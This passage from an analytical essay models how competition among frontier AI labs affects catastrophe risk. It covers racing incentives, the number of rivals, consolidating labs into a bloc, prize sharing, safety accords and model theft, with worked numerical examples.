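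The outsider's gamble from earlier shows when this happens. Suppose the bloc's victory is worth nothing to the outsider and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. Winning at a 33% risk is worth 0.67 − 0.33*C*. If the outsider thinks the bloc is just as dangerous, letting the bloc win is worth −0.33*C*, so it races however large *C* is. If it thinks the bloc's risk is only 5%, letting the bloc win is worth −0.05*C*, so it races only if *C* is below 2.4.

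Fear can restrain an outsider that believes the bloc is safer than the outsider itself would be. This gives the bloc a reason to let outsiders inspect its safety work, even if they learn nothing they can use.

Tan also proposes sharing the prize. In the same example, a binding promise that made the bloc's victory worth half as much to the outsider as the outsider's own victory would lower the threshold from 2.4 to 0.7. An outsider that considers a catastrophe about as bad as winning is good would then stop racing. Such a promise may be hard to believe, because the bloc would have to keep it after it no longer needed the outsider's cooperation.

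### How the number of rivals affects speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models how hard each lab races. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Faster research brings profits sooner and improves the lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it usually adds to a hazard that could destroy every lab. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

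*N* × *d* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *d* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the labs could win, and κ measures how much a head start helps. In the calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. *N* multiplies the discount rate because each lab counts only one *N*th of the hazard its speed adds. Under a common rule, the labs would count the whole hazard and ignore the contest, so they would accept any month of delay that lowered the hazard by *d*.

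| | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing power in capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The table holds the industry's hazard at any given pace fixed as the number of labs changes, but labs race harder when there are more of them. Going from three labs to two therefore lowers the risk by 22 points solely by weakening competition. The common rule lowers the risk far more because it removes competition altogether.

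The result changes if each lab adds a fixed hazard, as developers do in the running example. Competitive pressure then peaks at three labs. By Gan's formula, each of eight equal labs would require a hazard reduction of 6.1% to accept a month's delay, while each of three would require 8.3%. Merging six of the eight into one would therefore make the remaining competitors race harder. Total risk would still fall, from more than 85% to 75%, because fewer labs would be adding hazard.

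When one lab almost stops capability research, total risk falls only 27% as much as it would under a rule that bound all three labs. The other two labs respond by reducing the share of computing power they use for capability research, but only from 50% to 35%. When one lab adopts a milder limit, total risk falls 28% to 30% as much as it would if all three adopted that limit.

If one lab slows down, its rivals might speed up. When *N* labs are nearly equal, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. This multiple is 3 for three labs and 48 for eight, so a small slowdown is much more likely to lead others to slow down when few competitors remain. This is a modest argument for consolidating before slowing down.

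Competition also reduces the benefit of better safety methods. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the three labs don't change their speed, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But safer AI makes speed less dangerous, so the labs speed up, putting 61% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 66%. A bloc that gives outsiders safety methods should expect them to offset some of the benefit by going faster.

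Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed. If it led every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk would fall to 4%. Companies under an accord with no speed limit would form a weak bloc, because they would keep racing each other.

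Members could also stop racing by immediately sharing every capability finding with one another. No member could then get ahead of the others, and in the model they slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would keep some research private, and outsiders might obtain whatever the members shared.

### How merging changes the bloc

A merger's effects on the bloc itself are less predictable. In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe ways a merger could reduce or increase both racing and the risk of theft.

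Ending racing between the members should lower *q*, but teams inside one project can still compete, and government rules could reduce racing between companies that stay separate. Competition also improves safety in some ways, because rivals examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to attract customers who want safer products. A single project would lose much of this benefit.

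In the running example, losing the merged program's added safety would matter less than the number of attempts. If the merged program is no safer than one member was, the total risk rises from 23.1% to 27.1%. If the six companies remain separate and rules halve each one's risk, the total is 40.5%.

The bloc could also become faster or slower, which would change the outsiders' lag. Pooling computing power should speed it up. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, six equal companies would work about 2.4 times as fast together as one does alone. Hadshar and Davidson point out that going faster at first can reduce racing later, because a longer lead leaves more time to slow down. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer different ideas.

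China's response could cancel any gain in speed. China might merge its own companies, perhaps more efficiently than the West. It might also try to slow the Western project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. Suppose the merger would otherwise give the bloc an eight-month lead and a risk of 5.1%. If greater speed added four months to that lead, the risk would fall to 3.7%, but if China's response removed four months, it would rise to 7.2%.

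Without closure, the total risk varies only from 22.0% to 24.8% across this range. The effect can be far larger if China's response includes cutting corners. If one outsider's risk rises from 10% to 33% while the other's stays at 10%, the total rises from 23.1% to about 42%.

A single project could spend more on security, but it might have as many staff, data centers and suppliers to protect as several smaller projects combined. Governments could also help companies with security if they stayed separate. A merger might provoke larger and earlier attempts at theft, because the merged project would be a more valuable and more threatening target.

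If thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a frontier model from any one company, and the thefts are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one of six companies loses its model. A merged project with the same 10% chance would be much safer, but stronger attacks could raise its chance of theft toward 47%. Suppose a theft wipes out the bloc's eight-month lead, so that it makes its attempt at once with a 10% risk. The bloc's average risk is then 5.6% if the chance of theft is 10% and 7.4% if it is 47%.

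A theft could also increase the number of outsiders. If the stolen model reaches a group that had been too weak to make a critical attempt, and that group also carries a 10% risk, the total risk rises from 23.1% to 30.7%, even if the bloc's own risk stays at 5%.
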